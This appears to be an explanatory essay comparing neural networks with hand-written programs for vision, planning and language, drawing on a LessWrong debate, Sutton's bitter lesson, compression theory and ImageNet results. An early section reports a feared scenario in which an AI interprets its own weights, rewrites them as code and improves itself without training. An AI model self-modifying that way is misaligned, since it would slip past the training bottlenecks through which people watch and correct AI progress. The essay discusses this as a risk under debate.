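# Neural networks and hand-written algorithms compared on perception, planning and language

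## The dispute and the measures by which either side could win

A computer can make a decision by following rules written by a person, or by passing numbers through a neural network that learned its behaviour from examples. Engineers have used both methods for chess, translation, image recognition and self-driving cars, often inside one system. They disagree about which method suits open-ended tasks such as seeing, planning and using language. Some expect the large networks behind today's AI to be replaced by compact programs that run faster and that people can read. Others think the networks are large because the work is hard, and that arithmetic, where a few lines of code outperform any network, is an unusual case. The most direct statement of the disagreement is a 2023 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, between a pseudonymous writer, __RicG__, and Seth Herd,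 who has spent a couple of decades working with neural networks and thinking about how they perform human cognition.

### Networks, weights and training

A hand-written algorithm is a program whose decision rules a person wrote explicitly. Long division, for example, specifies every step, and anyone can trace how it reached its answer. A program still counts as hand-written if its author leaves a few numbers to tune, such as how many pawns a bishop is worth in chess.

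A neural network consists of many copies of one simple operation. Each unit takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a number of its own, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed curve f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The multipliers w and the offset b are the network's weights. Units stand in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the layer before it as its inputs. For a photograph, the first inputs are the brightnesses of the pixels and the last outputs might be scores for "dog" and "bicycle". Nobody chooses the weights by hand. They usually start out random, and training adjusts them. A training program runs the network on an example, computes a number L (the loss) for how far the output fell from the desired one, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers L:

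w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. Most current networks learn by this procedure, called gradient descent, which a training run repeats over many examples.

The learning rule fits on one line and is the same for photographs and French sentences. It can be short because it contains no information about dogs or French verbs. What the trained network has learned about them is stored in its weights. One layer connecting 1,000 inputs to 1,000 units has a million weights, and large language models (LLMs), which acquire their skill by predicting text, have billions. Epoch AI, a research institute, makes a similar distinction for brains, arguing that evolution optimised the way to design and train a network, while the particular weights are learned within a lifetime. The claim that intelligence rests on a simple algorithm can therefore refer to the learning rule or to the learned function.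 Hardly anyone in this dispute objects to it as a claim about the learning rule, and the disagreement is about the learned function.

### The exchange of 2023

In *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, __RicG__ (2023) feared that an AI could become capable enough to do interpretability research on itself, studying what its own trained network computes internally. Such a system could work out which algorithms its weights implement, write them as code, and replace all or part of the network with that code. It could then improve the code directly, without another expensive training run. Many people expect AI progress to stay gradual because training needs so much computing power and data. Neither requirement would slow this kind of self-improvement, since the system would need only its own weights and "pen and paper".

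The alarm assumes that the code would be better than the network it replaced. __RicG__ acknowledged that this depends on other assumptions, including that conversion is possible at all and that code is easier to reason about than weights. He was least confident that the extracted algorithms would run efficiently on available hardware, because graphics chips are already very good at matrix multiplication, which is most of a network's computation. His argument did not require the whole network to be converted. If it contained something like an "aesthetic box", the AI could leave that part as it was and rewrite the rest.

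Herd replied in the comments, which LessWrong collects under *All of __RicG__'s Comments + Replies*, that there is no known way to turn what networks do into an algorithm. __RicG__ pointed to a small network that researchers had trained on modular addition and then reverse-engineered, finding a roundabout method that a few lines of machine code could replace. He also argued that a network consists only of linear algebra and some fixed curves, so it is already a formula that one could write out and perhaps approximate with a simpler one. A program that multiplies the same matrices is explicit, but it is as big as the network and takes as much computation to run, so this second argument does not establish his claim, which requires a smaller or faster equivalent. __RicG__ acknowledged that the network may sometimes be simpler than the algorithm.

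__RicG__'s best argument is that gradient descent moves by small steps, so it should miss solutions that can't be reached through a series of small improvements, whereas a designer can build them directly. Evolution has the same limit. It could not make bones out of steel, however useful they would be, because no series of small improvements leads from bone to steel, and a slightly wrong recipe for steel does not yield something slightly steel-like. This is a good reason to think that training misses some algorithms, but it doesn't show that those include better ways to see or to talk. __RicG__ conceded that nothing hard-coded came close even to GPT-2, an early LLM.

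Herd agreed that the brain does arithmetic in a "wildly inefficient" way and that code does it far better, but he placed arithmetic at one end of a spectrum, far from most of cognition. Planning was his main example. He was fairly sure that people solve new problems with something like Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that tries out sequences of actions in the mind, samples how they might turn out and explores the promising branches further. The procedure is simple enough to write as an algorithm, but its power comes from estimates of which ideas bear on the problem and how much reward each branch is likely to bring. Large networks supply those estimates, and Herd did not think anyone could compress them much into code, because he thought the problem was hard enough to require that much computation. He expected distillation, in which engineers train a smaller network to imitate a larger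 one, to do about as well as any method could.

He also argued that arithmetic is closed, meaning that people know exactly how it works and further experience would add nothing. Most other skills keep improving with experience, which a network can absorb efficiently. Refining the network into an algorithm might make it faster, but he thought it would destroy the ability to learn, which he considered at least as important. __RicG__ answered that he was talking about the learned algorithm, not the learning algorithm, and that writing poems would also become a closed function once somebody knew exactly how GPT-4 does it.

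Herd's point about learning is weaker for an LLM than for a brain, because an LLM in ordinary use has fixed weights and improves when its makers train it again. Code improves when somebody edits it, and in __RicG__'s scenario the editor is an AI with every reason to keep editing. "Destroys" is therefore too strong if the editor is good enough, but about right if a team of people must find and fix each error by hand.

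Herd and __RicG__ agreed more than the title of the post suggests. Both would put arithmetic and the basic structure of the search in code. They disagreed about how much of cognition resembles arithmetic, which Herd named as the crux, and neither offered a measurement of it. Herd said he had not yet justified his view. __RicG__ asked twice for a non-trivial algorithm that works better inside a network than as code, and Herd did not name one.

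### Three claims in one

The prediction that programs will replace networks covers three claims: that people will write the better programs, that AI systems will write them, and that someone will convert existing networks into programs. Evidence for one claim often has little bearing on the others.

Despite decades of work, people have a poor record of writing programs by hand for vision, speech and robots. A common explanation is that nobody can write down what they do not know they are doing. Physical Intelligence, a company that trains networks to control robots, says that people cannot program physical skills because they do not understand them consciously. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is plausible for holding a pencil or picking up a knife. It applies only to human authors, because an AI system that studies a network's weights or test results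 does not depend on introspection. Such a system could also write and maintain much longer programs than any human team would tolerate. Past human failures are therefore weak evidence against AI-written programs.

Conversion is the narrower task of finding a more efficient description of behaviour that already exists. The steel-bones argument does not support it, because an algorithm that training could not reach is not in the weights to be extracted. That argument favours an AI that designs new programs, whereas the first half of __RicG__'s scenario is about extraction. In his scenario, the AI first extracts its algorithms and then improves them, but one step could work without the other.

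### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it is comparatively easy to get computers to play checkers at an adult level, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which has refined sight and movement in animals over hundreds of millions of years. Those skills are therefore elaborate and feel effortless, while abstract reasoning is recent, clumsy and not very difficult in itself. Herd cited this paradox in support of his view.

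Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, took up almost the same question as the LessWrong exchange. He wrote that a few cogwheels in Pascal's calculator add better than a human mind because they encode only the few bits that addition uses. Matching the whole brain would take around 100 trillion calculations per second, or about a million personal computers of the time, if a program did the work of each group of a few hundred neurons separately. Simulating every neuron would require a good wiring diagram and a lot of computing power, but no new ideas about how thinking works. A program that reproduced the brain's function in larger blocks would need less computing power but be harder to find, because the space of possible programs grows. Traditional AI researchers hoped that, using this approach, "lifetimes of work by world-class geniuses" might produce a humanlike program that could run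 on existing computers. Moravec doubted this, because even the most efficient program might need many times the power of those computers, and devising it might be beyond human ability.

In a parenthesis, Moravec imagined avoiding the choice with very powerful compilers, which are programs that translate other programs into a form a machine can run quickly. These compilers would turn a neuron-level simulation into extremely efficient code with the same inputs and outputs. This is the conversion claim, which __RicG__ made 23 years later. Moravec thought such a compiler would need superhuman mental power, though perhaps of a narrow kind, because it would be solving the problem of AI by itself.

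Moravec's paradox is poor evidence for either side. Arvind Narayanan's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Tic-tac-toe is easy for people and machines, and predicting share prices is hard for both, but AI researchers find neither interesting. Leaving such tasks out makes it seem that whatever is easy for people is hard for machines. Vision was a standard example of the paradox until around 2012, when deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) sharply improved object recognition. Narayanan prefers to separate closed domains, which have a complete set of rules, from open ones, and he finds that symbolic reasoning works well only in domains that are closed and very narrow. His distinction fits Herd's remark about arithmetic better than the paradox does. Moravec's observation holds only as a description of the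 programs people could write in 1988, and networks have since done much of what those programs could not.

### The bitter lesson and a reply

The best-known generalisation from AI's history comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years, general methods that exploit computation have far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it eventually overtakes one that relies on its designer's insight. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract by doing much more computation. He thought researchers draw the wrong conclusion because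 built-in knowledge always helps at first.

In the essay, Sutton named two methods that scale, search and learning. Search is a short explicit procedure, so the essay is not a verdict for networks over code. By his own account, learning played little part in the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. He opposed writing the contents of a mind into a program, such as ideas about space, objects or other agents. He called these contents "irredeemably complex" and wanted people to build in only the methods that can discover them. His position is close to Herd's on the learned function and allows plenty of simple code around it.

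Six days later the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) answered with *A Better Lesson*, arguing that neural networks still rely on human design, only in different places. Image networks use convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, because people knew that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. People also choose the architecture and training regime, collect and label the examples, and design special chips to run the result. As an example of an error caused by something missing from the design, Brooks cited a driving network that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. He attributed the mistake to the network's lack of colour constancy, the ability to judge an object's real colour under changing light. He concluded that one must count "the total cost of any solution".

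Brooks is surely right that the human work did not disappear, but he did not measure how much of it remained. The amount matters because an engineer designs a convolution once and it works for every kind of object, while hand-written rules for dogs are of little use for bicycles. Brooks also compared the 2,500 watts that a self-driving car needed for its computers with the 20 watts of a human brain. But the brain is itself a network that learns, so the gap is evidence against the hardware of 2019 more than against neural networks in general.

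LLMs have since made the bitter lesson harder to apply. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*), Sutton said that they are clearly a way of using massive computation and also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, since people wrote the text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake LLMs. He also said that search and learning had "totally won" the old contest with hand-built knowledge. Patel then asked whether hand-crafted AI might make sense again in a future with millions of AI researchers, whose labour would grow as fast as computing power. Sutton doubted that such systems would gain by teaching one another what they could learn from experience. But he also called the bitter lesson an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70, so he does not offer it as proof against AI-written programs.

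### What would count as winning

Four measures cover most of what the two sides claim.

Quality of result is how well a system does the task on the same inputs and under the same scoring as its rival. An average score can mislead because open-ended tasks have a long tail, many rare cases that together make up a large share of the inputs. A program with rules for the common cases may score well until the test includes the rare ones.

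Computation per decision is the number of operations needed to produce one answer. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated that a robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in an image. A million such detections ten times a second, roughly the output of a human retina, therefore take a billion instructions per second. A plain layered network needs about one multiplication and one addition per weight on every run, so a larger network takes more computation to run as well as more memory to store. Training takes additional computation, but it is done once, so its share per decision is small if the network then makes billions of decisions.

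Brooks wanted to restore the human effort of building a system as a measure. This effort includes writing rules, designing architectures, labelling examples and tuning. Developers rarely publish their hours, so most comparisons must rely on rough substitutes such as the number of hand-made features. Michael Nielsen noted in a commentary on Sutton's essay that Deep Blue, the 1997 chess machine, had about 8,000 features for judging a position, many based on expert knowledge. He regards the machine as a hybrid that owed its success as much to expert knowledge as to search.

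Herd's measure is the ability to improve with experience. A system may improve when its makers give it more data without redesigning it, or it may keep learning while in use. Sutton complains that LLMs do not keep learning while in use. Hand-written code does neither unless its author built in a way to learn. Otherwise, its progress depends on the people or AI systems that revise it.

If a hand-written program uses less computation than a network but produces worse results, which one is better depends on the use. The strongest evidence for __RicG__'s position would be an open-ended task on which explicit code matched a good network with clearly less computation. The strongest evidence for Herd's would be systems whose quality fell when engineers replaced the learned estimates with rules and left the search unchanged. If a hybrid wins, it would be useful to know which of its parts engineers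 could replace without making it worse.

Any such result also needs a date. Nielsen objected that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. He guessed, admittedly without evidence, that on 1997 computers the method of AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself chess from the rules alone, would have lost badly to Deep Blue. People still write operating systems and program pocket calculators by hand, and Nielsen thought training would not take over that work for decades, if ever.

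## Theoretical reasons to expect a short program or a large one

__RicG__ and Herd disagreed about how far anyone could compress what a network has learned. Mathematicians have an exact measure for this, called description length or Kolmogorov complexity. The description length K(x) of a piece of data x is the number of bits in the shortest program p that prints x and stops:

K(x) = min { |p| : running p prints x }

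K, the length of the shortest program that prints a string, is very small for a million repetitions of "01", because a one-line loop prints them. For a million coin flips, K is almost certainly close to a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the size of a translator between the two languages. K can also be defined for a skill, as the length of the shortest program that gives the right answers.

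Writing a working program shows that the description length is no larger than that program. Showing that no shorter program exists is much harder. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a theorem by Gregory Chaitin rules out any proof that a particular string's K, the length of its shortest program, is above some limit, often no more than a few thousand bits. A large network holds billions of bits, so nobody could prove that it resists compression, even if Herd is right that it does. Theory can still indicate which kinds of task tend to need long programs.

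### Perfect chess in a few lines

Description length ignores running time, and chess shows how much that matters. Two lines are enough to define the value of any position for White:

value(finished game) = 1 for a White win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a Black win

value(any other position) = the highest value among the possible next positions if White is to move, the lowest if Black is to move

A short program can play perfect chess by exhaustive search, given the rules of the game, including the draw rules that stop it from going on forever. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) describes this kind of search. According to Wikipedia's *Shannon number*, he assumed about 10³ possibilities for each pair of moves and about 40 pairs in a typical game, which gives 10¹²⁰ possible games. A computer that examined a billion billion games per second would need about 3 × 10⁹⁴ years.

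Instead of searching, a chess program could store the best move for every position. Looking up a move would take almost no time, but Shannon put the number of positions at roughly 10⁴³, far more than any computer can store. An exhaustive search would play equally perfect chess with a much shorter program, but far more slowly. Every usable chess program falls between the two in both length and speed.

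The size of a trained network is ambiguous for the same reason. A program that contained the rules of chess, AlphaZero's short training procedure and a seed for the random starting weights could regenerate the trained weights. By Kolmogorov's measure, the large network therefore has a short description. Finzi and colleagues think it clearly misses the mark to conclude that AlphaZero learned little or nothing, and they propose a measure with a time limit. Among the programs that finish within T steps, they choose the program P that minimises

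|P| + the average number of bits needed to record the data, given P's predictions

They call the length of that program the epiplexity of the data. It measures how much structure an observer with limited computation can extract. This time-limited length matters more for practical systems because a tight time limit can rule out every short program, as it does in chess.

### Legg's theorem

In 2006 the AI researcher Shane Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether a simple program could learn to predict every sequence of moderate complexity. His predictors read the bits of a sequence so far and guess the next bit. He allowed them unlimited time, memory and data, as long as they always produce a guess. A predictor has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that if a predictor p can learn every sequence with a description length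 of up to n bits, then

K(p) ≥ n − c

where c is a constant that does not depend on n or p.

To prove this, take any predictor and build a sequence by writing down the opposite of each of its guesses:

x₁ = 1 − p(nothing yet), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), …

For example, suppose a predictor guesses 0 at the start and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat. Flipping each guess gives the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which the predictor gets entirely wrong. A program that prints this sequence needs only the predictor and a few lines to flip its guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence of about its own complexity. If a predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, the sequence that defeats it must be more complex than n, so the predictor's own complexity must be at least about n. Legg also described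 a predictor only slightly longer than n bits that learns all these sequences, so the bound is almost exact.

This does not prove that vision or language needs a large program. The theorem covers every sequence up to a given complexity, including sequences built to defeat a particular predictor, and there is no reason to think photographs or sentences are like that. Simple predictors can also learn some sequences that are far more complex than themselves. For example, if a sequence ends in endless zeros, a program that always guesses 0 will be right from the point where the zeros begin, however complex the earlier part is.

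Running time weakens the theorem further. Legg showed that a single short predictor can learn every sequence that some program generates in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for the nth bit. After n bits, this predictor runs all programs of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and copies one whose output matches the data. After 100 bits, a single guess takes up to about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps, so the method, like exhaustive search in chess, is short but too slow to use. If a computer could simulate the world in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for the nth bit, then any reason to expect a large predictor has to come from a limit on running time, not from description length alone. Legg noted that his theorem still holds for measures of complexity that count time as well as length, which means that a very general predictor can be short only if it is slow.

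The theorem also allows a short learning rule to produce a large network, as the LessWrong post *Glass box learners want to be black box* points out for transformers, the type of network behind LLMs. A commenter on the post asked whether a fact like "tires are usually black" would appear in the source code of an intelligent program. If so, the code would need a huge number of such facts and be as hard to read as a network. Otherwise, the code would have to be a learning algorithm, and the facts would end up in whatever it learned.

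Legg's theorem rules out a short program that can learn to predict every sequence. A short program can succeed only if it suits the sequences it meets, and the theorem doesn't show how well one could suit the sequences in our world. Legg also proved that, beyond a complexity of around 1,000 bits, nobody can prove that a given predictor learns every sequence up to that complexity. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

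### Feldman's long tail

Vitaly Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a better reason to expect large programs, because his argument starts from a property that researchers have observed in real images and text. He wanted to explain why the best image classifiers fit almost all their training examples, even strange or mislabelled ones. He measured how far a training algorithm memorises an example by comparing two probabilities:

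memorisation = P(correct on the example after training with it) − P(correct on the example after training without it)

Photographs of birds show many species from many angles against many backgrounds. A few of these combinations are common, but most are rare. In a collection of n photographs, many combinations appear exactly once. Some of these make up about one in n of all bird photographs, so memorising the example will probably help with a later picture. Others are so rare that they will hardly ever recur. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the two, so an algorithm that avoids memorising the very rare cases also loses the useful ones.

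Feldman turned this into a bound:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (number of examples of once-seen kinds that the system gets wrong)

Here τ is the expected share of future inputs of a kind seen exactly once. He worked out a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. The optimal error is around 15% when there are ten possible labels, and a system that does not fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

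A simpler, invented case shows how this affects the size of a program. Suppose one program must decide whether a parcel weighs more than 10 kg, and another must decide whether a plant is poisonous. The parcel program needs a single comparison, however many parcels it processes, and leaving out any one training example would make almost no difference. For the plant program, half of the plants belong to 100 common species, and the other half are divided equally among 10,000 rare species. Assume each species has an independent 50% chance of being poisonous.

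With 20,000 training examples, each common species appears about 100 times and each rare species appears once on average. By chance, about 3,679 rare species never appear, 3,679 appear exactly once and 2,642 appear more often. The following results assume that the program guesses whenever it has no stored answer.

| What the plant program stores | Rare species stored | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
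| Common species only | 0 | 75.0% |
| Also rare species seen at least twice | 2,642 | 81.6% |
| Also rare species seen once | 6,321 | 90.8% |
| Every species | 10,000 | 100% |

Leaving out the species seen only once doubles the error from 9.2% to 18.4%. A perfect program has to reproduce 10,100 random yes-or-no answers, which take 10,100 bits to store directly. The chance that any program could save even 20 of those bits is below one in a million. The parcel rule, by contrast, fits in a few dozen bits.

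But 10,100 bits is little more than a kilobyte, and a large network has billions of weights. The example assumes that the program can already recognise each species, which is the harder part. Feldman's argument therefore shows that an accurate program can't be very short, but it doesn't explain why real networks are so large. It also doesn't favour networks over hand-written code, since a hand-written program could consult a long table. Feldman expected the argument to cover even methods that simply compare each new input with stored examples.

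The argument also depends on the rare answers being hard to predict from the rest of the data. If every plant in one family is poisonous, a single rule can replace many entries in the table. Feldman also showed that memorising kinds seen only once makes almost no difference when no kind has a frequency near one in n. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, leaves open how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets.

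There is some direct evidence that memorising examples improves accuracy. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later removed memorised examples from standard image collections, and networks trained on the remainder were significantly less accurate. Feldman also cites experiments with private training, which prevents a network from memorising individual labels. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits, where examples vary little, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Private training could reduce accuracy in other ways, so the removal experiments are more convincing. Memorised examples may also help a system with new combinations of rare features, according to *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025).

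### The case for a short program

Cryptography offers a precise example of what __RicG__ compared to steel bones, a short rule that training can't find. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a secret key into a much longer string, and no reasonably fast test can tell that string from coin flips. Cryptographers believe but have not proved that these generators exist. Finzi and colleagues proved that a learner with limited time finds almost no structure in such data, even though a short program produced it. The random-looking plant answers could, in principle, come from a generator like this. A network's failure to find a short rule is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

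This helps __RicG__'s argument only if the designer has knowledge that the training process lacks. People have such knowledge of arithmetic because they defined its rules. An AI with limited time and only the network's training data would do no better than the network.

A large network may also be a crude approximation to a simple rule. In Conway's Game of Life, one short rule switches the cells of a grid on and off, producing patterns that drift and collide. An observer with enough computing power can apply the rule at every step, but Finzi and colleagues point out that one with less power has to learn the types of pattern, their speeds and the results of their collisions. Someone who saw only that catalogue might think the Game of Life was complicated. A network trained on photographs or text could likewise be a catalogue of the consequences of a few laws. Legg's and Feldman's theorems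 don't rule this out.

Another reason for doubt is that researchers may well find a general method that makes today's networks look clumsy, as happened with expert systems. In the 1970s, these systems reasoned from databases of facts using many improvised rules, and their builders could have argued that a messy world requires messy programs. Judea Pearl and others then developed probabilistic graphical models, which handle uncertainty with one consistent method and replaced improvised rules in areas such as medical diagnosis. But past advances of this kind mostly gave people better ways to learn or calculate. Graphical models still need someone to supply or learn the probabilities that link a disease to its symptoms. Similarly, a faster way to multiply matrices would speed up networks without reducing the number of weights.

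### When the larger program is cheaper

Even if a simple rule exists, a longer approximation can take less computation to run. Finzi and colleagues tested this on a row of cells that follows rule 54. Each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours, so a table with eight entries contains the whole rule. The researchers trained some transformers to predict the final row directly and others to work through the rows in between. With little computing power, the direct networks did better, and their estimated description length grew as computing power increased. Beyond a certain threshold, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and the estimated length dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the short rule.

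Finzi and colleagues consider this reversal uncommon. With natural data, they expect more computing power will usually reveal more structure. They estimated that web text contains more learnable structure than chess game records, and that small photographs contain the least. Nobody can search through all possible programs, so they based these estimates on trained networks, and a shorter program could exist in each case.

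The experiment compared networks only with other networks. A person who knew rule 54 could simulate 64 cells for 48 steps, the size used in a related experiment, with 3,072 table lookups, while even a modest transformer performs millions of multiplications. Explicit code would therefore be shorter and need less computation. A larger approximation saves computation only when the exact rule is slow to run, as it is in chess. As an extreme case, Blum's speedup theorem shows that for some artificial problems, every program has a faster one. A commenter on *Glass box learners want to be black box* attributed the gain to replacing long calculations with stored answers.

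Some tasks are slow because they require working backwards from a result to its cause. Finzi and colleagues quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's example of predicting the murderer's name in a detective story. The author can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but the reader has to infer the name from the clues. They tested the same idea by training networks to predict the outcome of another cell rule when up to five of the 32 starting bits were hidden. The computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits, as it would if the network had to try every possibility. The networks also learned more structure than the rule contained. Vision poses a similar problem. The physics that turns a scene into an image is well understood, but a viewer has to infer the scene from the image, and a program that does this may be long or slow even if the physical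 laws are short.

### A prediction

These arguments suggest that explicit programs should do best where the rule is short, known and quick to run. Arithmetic meets all three conditions. The plant task has no short rule, the learner does not know the rule that generates a pseudorandom string, and the rule for perfect chess takes too long to run. On problems like the plant task and chess, systems that store a lot of learned information should produce better results for the same amount of computation. In systems that combine the two methods, code should handle the parts with exact rules that run quickly, such as the legal moves of a game, and learned networks should supply the estimates.

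The boundary can move as faster computers make some slow rules practical and as people or AI systems discover new rules. Neither change shortens a list of facts that follow no rule. The prediction would be wrong if a compact program matched the best networks on a task with a long tail while using less computation. It would also be wrong if networks regularly beat direct calculation on tasks whose rules are short, known and quick to run.

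## Recognising objects in photographs

Naming the objects in a photograph involves many rare cases and has no known short rule, so according to the theory, systems that rely on stored, learned information should do better. Hand-designed and fully learned systems competed on this task with the same pictures and the same scoring, and the learned systems won. Researchers have since put fixed parts back into the winning systems and measured how much accuracy is lost.

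### A recogniser of 2011

The best recognisers of 2011 started by computing local descriptors, lists of numbers that each describe a small square of the picture. The best known is SIFT, by the computer scientist David Lowe. Pixel values change with the lighting, so SIFT records how brightness changes from one pixel to the next. At each pixel in a 16 × 16 square, the program finds the direction in which brightness rises fastest and how steeply it rises. It divides the square into 16 cells and adds up the steepness in each cell for each of eight directions, which gives 16 × 8 = 128 numbers. These numbers change little if the picture gets brighter or the object moves by a pixel or two.

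A photograph yields thousands of descriptors, and the next step pooled them into one long list. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, set out a leading version, the Fisher vector. It needs a visual vocabulary of K typical descriptors, or prototypes. A fitting procedure finds them from the training photographs and gives each one an average μₖ, a spread σₖ and a frequency πₖ. For every descriptor l in a new photograph and every prototype k, the program calculates

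γₖ(l) · (l − μₖ) / (σₖ · √πₖ)

where γₖ(l) is the degree to which l belongs to prototype k. This measures how the descriptors near a prototype differ from it. The program adds similar numbers for frequency and spread, then averages everything over the picture. If each descriptor has D numbers, the pooled list has K(1 + 2D).

Finally, a linear classifier gave each category a score, which was a weighted sum of the numbers in the list. Training set the weights.

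People designed the descriptor and the pooling formula, but the vocabulary and the classifier were learned from data, so the system was a hybrid. It was also large. With 256 prototypes and 128-number descriptors, the pooled list had 65,792 numbers, so a classifier for 1,000 categories needed about 66 million weights.

### The ImageNet contest of 2012

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual contest that settled whether neural networks or hand-written algorithms were better at recognising objects in photographs. Teams trained their programs on more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, then used them to label new ones. Each photograph had one correct label but could show several objects, so a program was allowed five guesses and made an error only if all five were wrong.

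The winners of 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed features and had errors of 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, later known as AlexNet, which took raw pixel colours as input and had 60 million weights. Its error was 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training data. The best of the other five teams used Fisher vectors and had an error of 26.2%. The organisers changed some categories from year to year, so only the 2012 results can be compared exactly with each other.

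Size alone can't explain the network's lead of almost ten points, since a Fisher-vector classifier could have just as many weights. The main difference was that training also shaped the network's features, although, as Brooks pointed out, its designers had built in convolution. The hand-designed method didn't clearly need less computation, either. If a photograph yields 10,000 descriptors, comparing them all with 256 prototypes takes about 330 million multiplications before pooling and classification, while AlexNet needs roughly 700 million in total.

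Almost every team switched to convolutional networks in 2013, and the winning error fell to 11.7% that year and 6.7% in 2014. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the error was 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person. The organisers then retired the classification contest.

### How far fixed features can go

Perhaps SIFT was simply a poor choice, and better mathematics could produce features that need no training. The most thorough attempt is the scattering transform, developed by the mathematician Stéphane Mallat and his colleagues. It filters the picture x with wavelets ψ, small striped patterns at several sizes and angles, discards the sign of the result and blurs it with φ. It then filters the unblurred result again to recover detail that the blurring removed. In simplified form,

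S₁ = |x ⋆ ψ| ⋆ φ

S₂ = ||x ⋆ ψ| ⋆ ψ′| ⋆ φ

where ⋆ means sliding a filter across the picture. A formula defines every filter. Small shifts and distortions of the picture change the output in a simple, predictable way, so a linear classifier can learn to ignore them.

The scattering transform works well when shifts and distortions are the main difficulty, as with handwritten digits. *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (Oyallon and Mallat, 2014) reports results on small collections of object photographs that are comparable to those of features learned without labels. ImageNet also contains cluttered backgrounds and objects whose parts vary, and the transform accounts for neither.

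In *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*, Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019) measured how much learning the transform needs on ImageNet. With a linear classifier, it included the right label among its five guesses 44.7% of the time. Replacing that classifier with a network like AlexNet's final layers raised this to 65.3%, but the connections between the two hidden layers alone have about 17 million learned weights. The researchers then added a learned dictionary of 2,048 patterns, with only about 500,000 weights, and described each part of the picture as a combination of a few patterns. This raised accuracy to 81.0%, slightly above a standard version of AlexNet. It also discarded nearly half of the signal, but most of what was lost seems to have been variation that does not help to tell categories apart.

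Fixed filters reduce accuracy less when more learned layers follow them. In *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017), a ten-layer network on top of the scattering transform, which uses fixed filters, had an error of 11.4%, compared with 11.1% for a fully learned network. Systems with fixed filters can still be larger than fully learned ones. The scattering designs in *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020) have 25.9 to 31.2 million weights, while ResNet-18, a common learned network, has 11.7 million.

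Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*, used a simpler method based on 2,048 small patches copied at random from the training photographs. For each patch of a new picture, their program finds the most similar stored patches, then averages these results over regions of the picture and passes them to a linear classifier. It was right 57.6% of the time on ImageNet, well above scattering with a linear classifier. The patches are not optimised, but it matters that they come from data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, replacing them with random noise lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, whereas optimising them by training made almost no difference.

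With one extra learned layer, the patch method scored 88.5% on CIFAR-10, close to AlexNet's 89.1%. On ImageNet, a similar version scored 62.1%, compared with AlexNet's 79.1%. Thiry and colleagues had shrunk the ImageNet photographs to save computation, which typically lowers a standard network's accuracy by 5 to 10 points, but that probably accounts for only part of the gap. Simple features can therefore be competitive on ten categories but far behind on a thousand.

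In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) instead kept the old way of pooling and had a network learn the descriptors. Their BagNet scores every small patch separately for every category and averages the scores, ignoring where the patches were. Earlier systems of this type, with hand-designed descriptors, had reached about 75%. BagNet reached 87.6% with patches 33 pixels wide, so the descriptors had been a bigger weakness than the pooling. But BagNet has to run a deep network on each patch, and it handled only 155 pictures a second, compared with 570 for the ordinary network it was based on.

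| System | What was learned | Right within five guesses on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering, linear classifier | Classifier | 44.7% |
| Stored patches, linear classifier | Classifier, with patches copied from training photographs | 57.6% |
| Scattering, larger classifier | Classifier | 65.3% |
| AlexNet | All weights | 79.1% |
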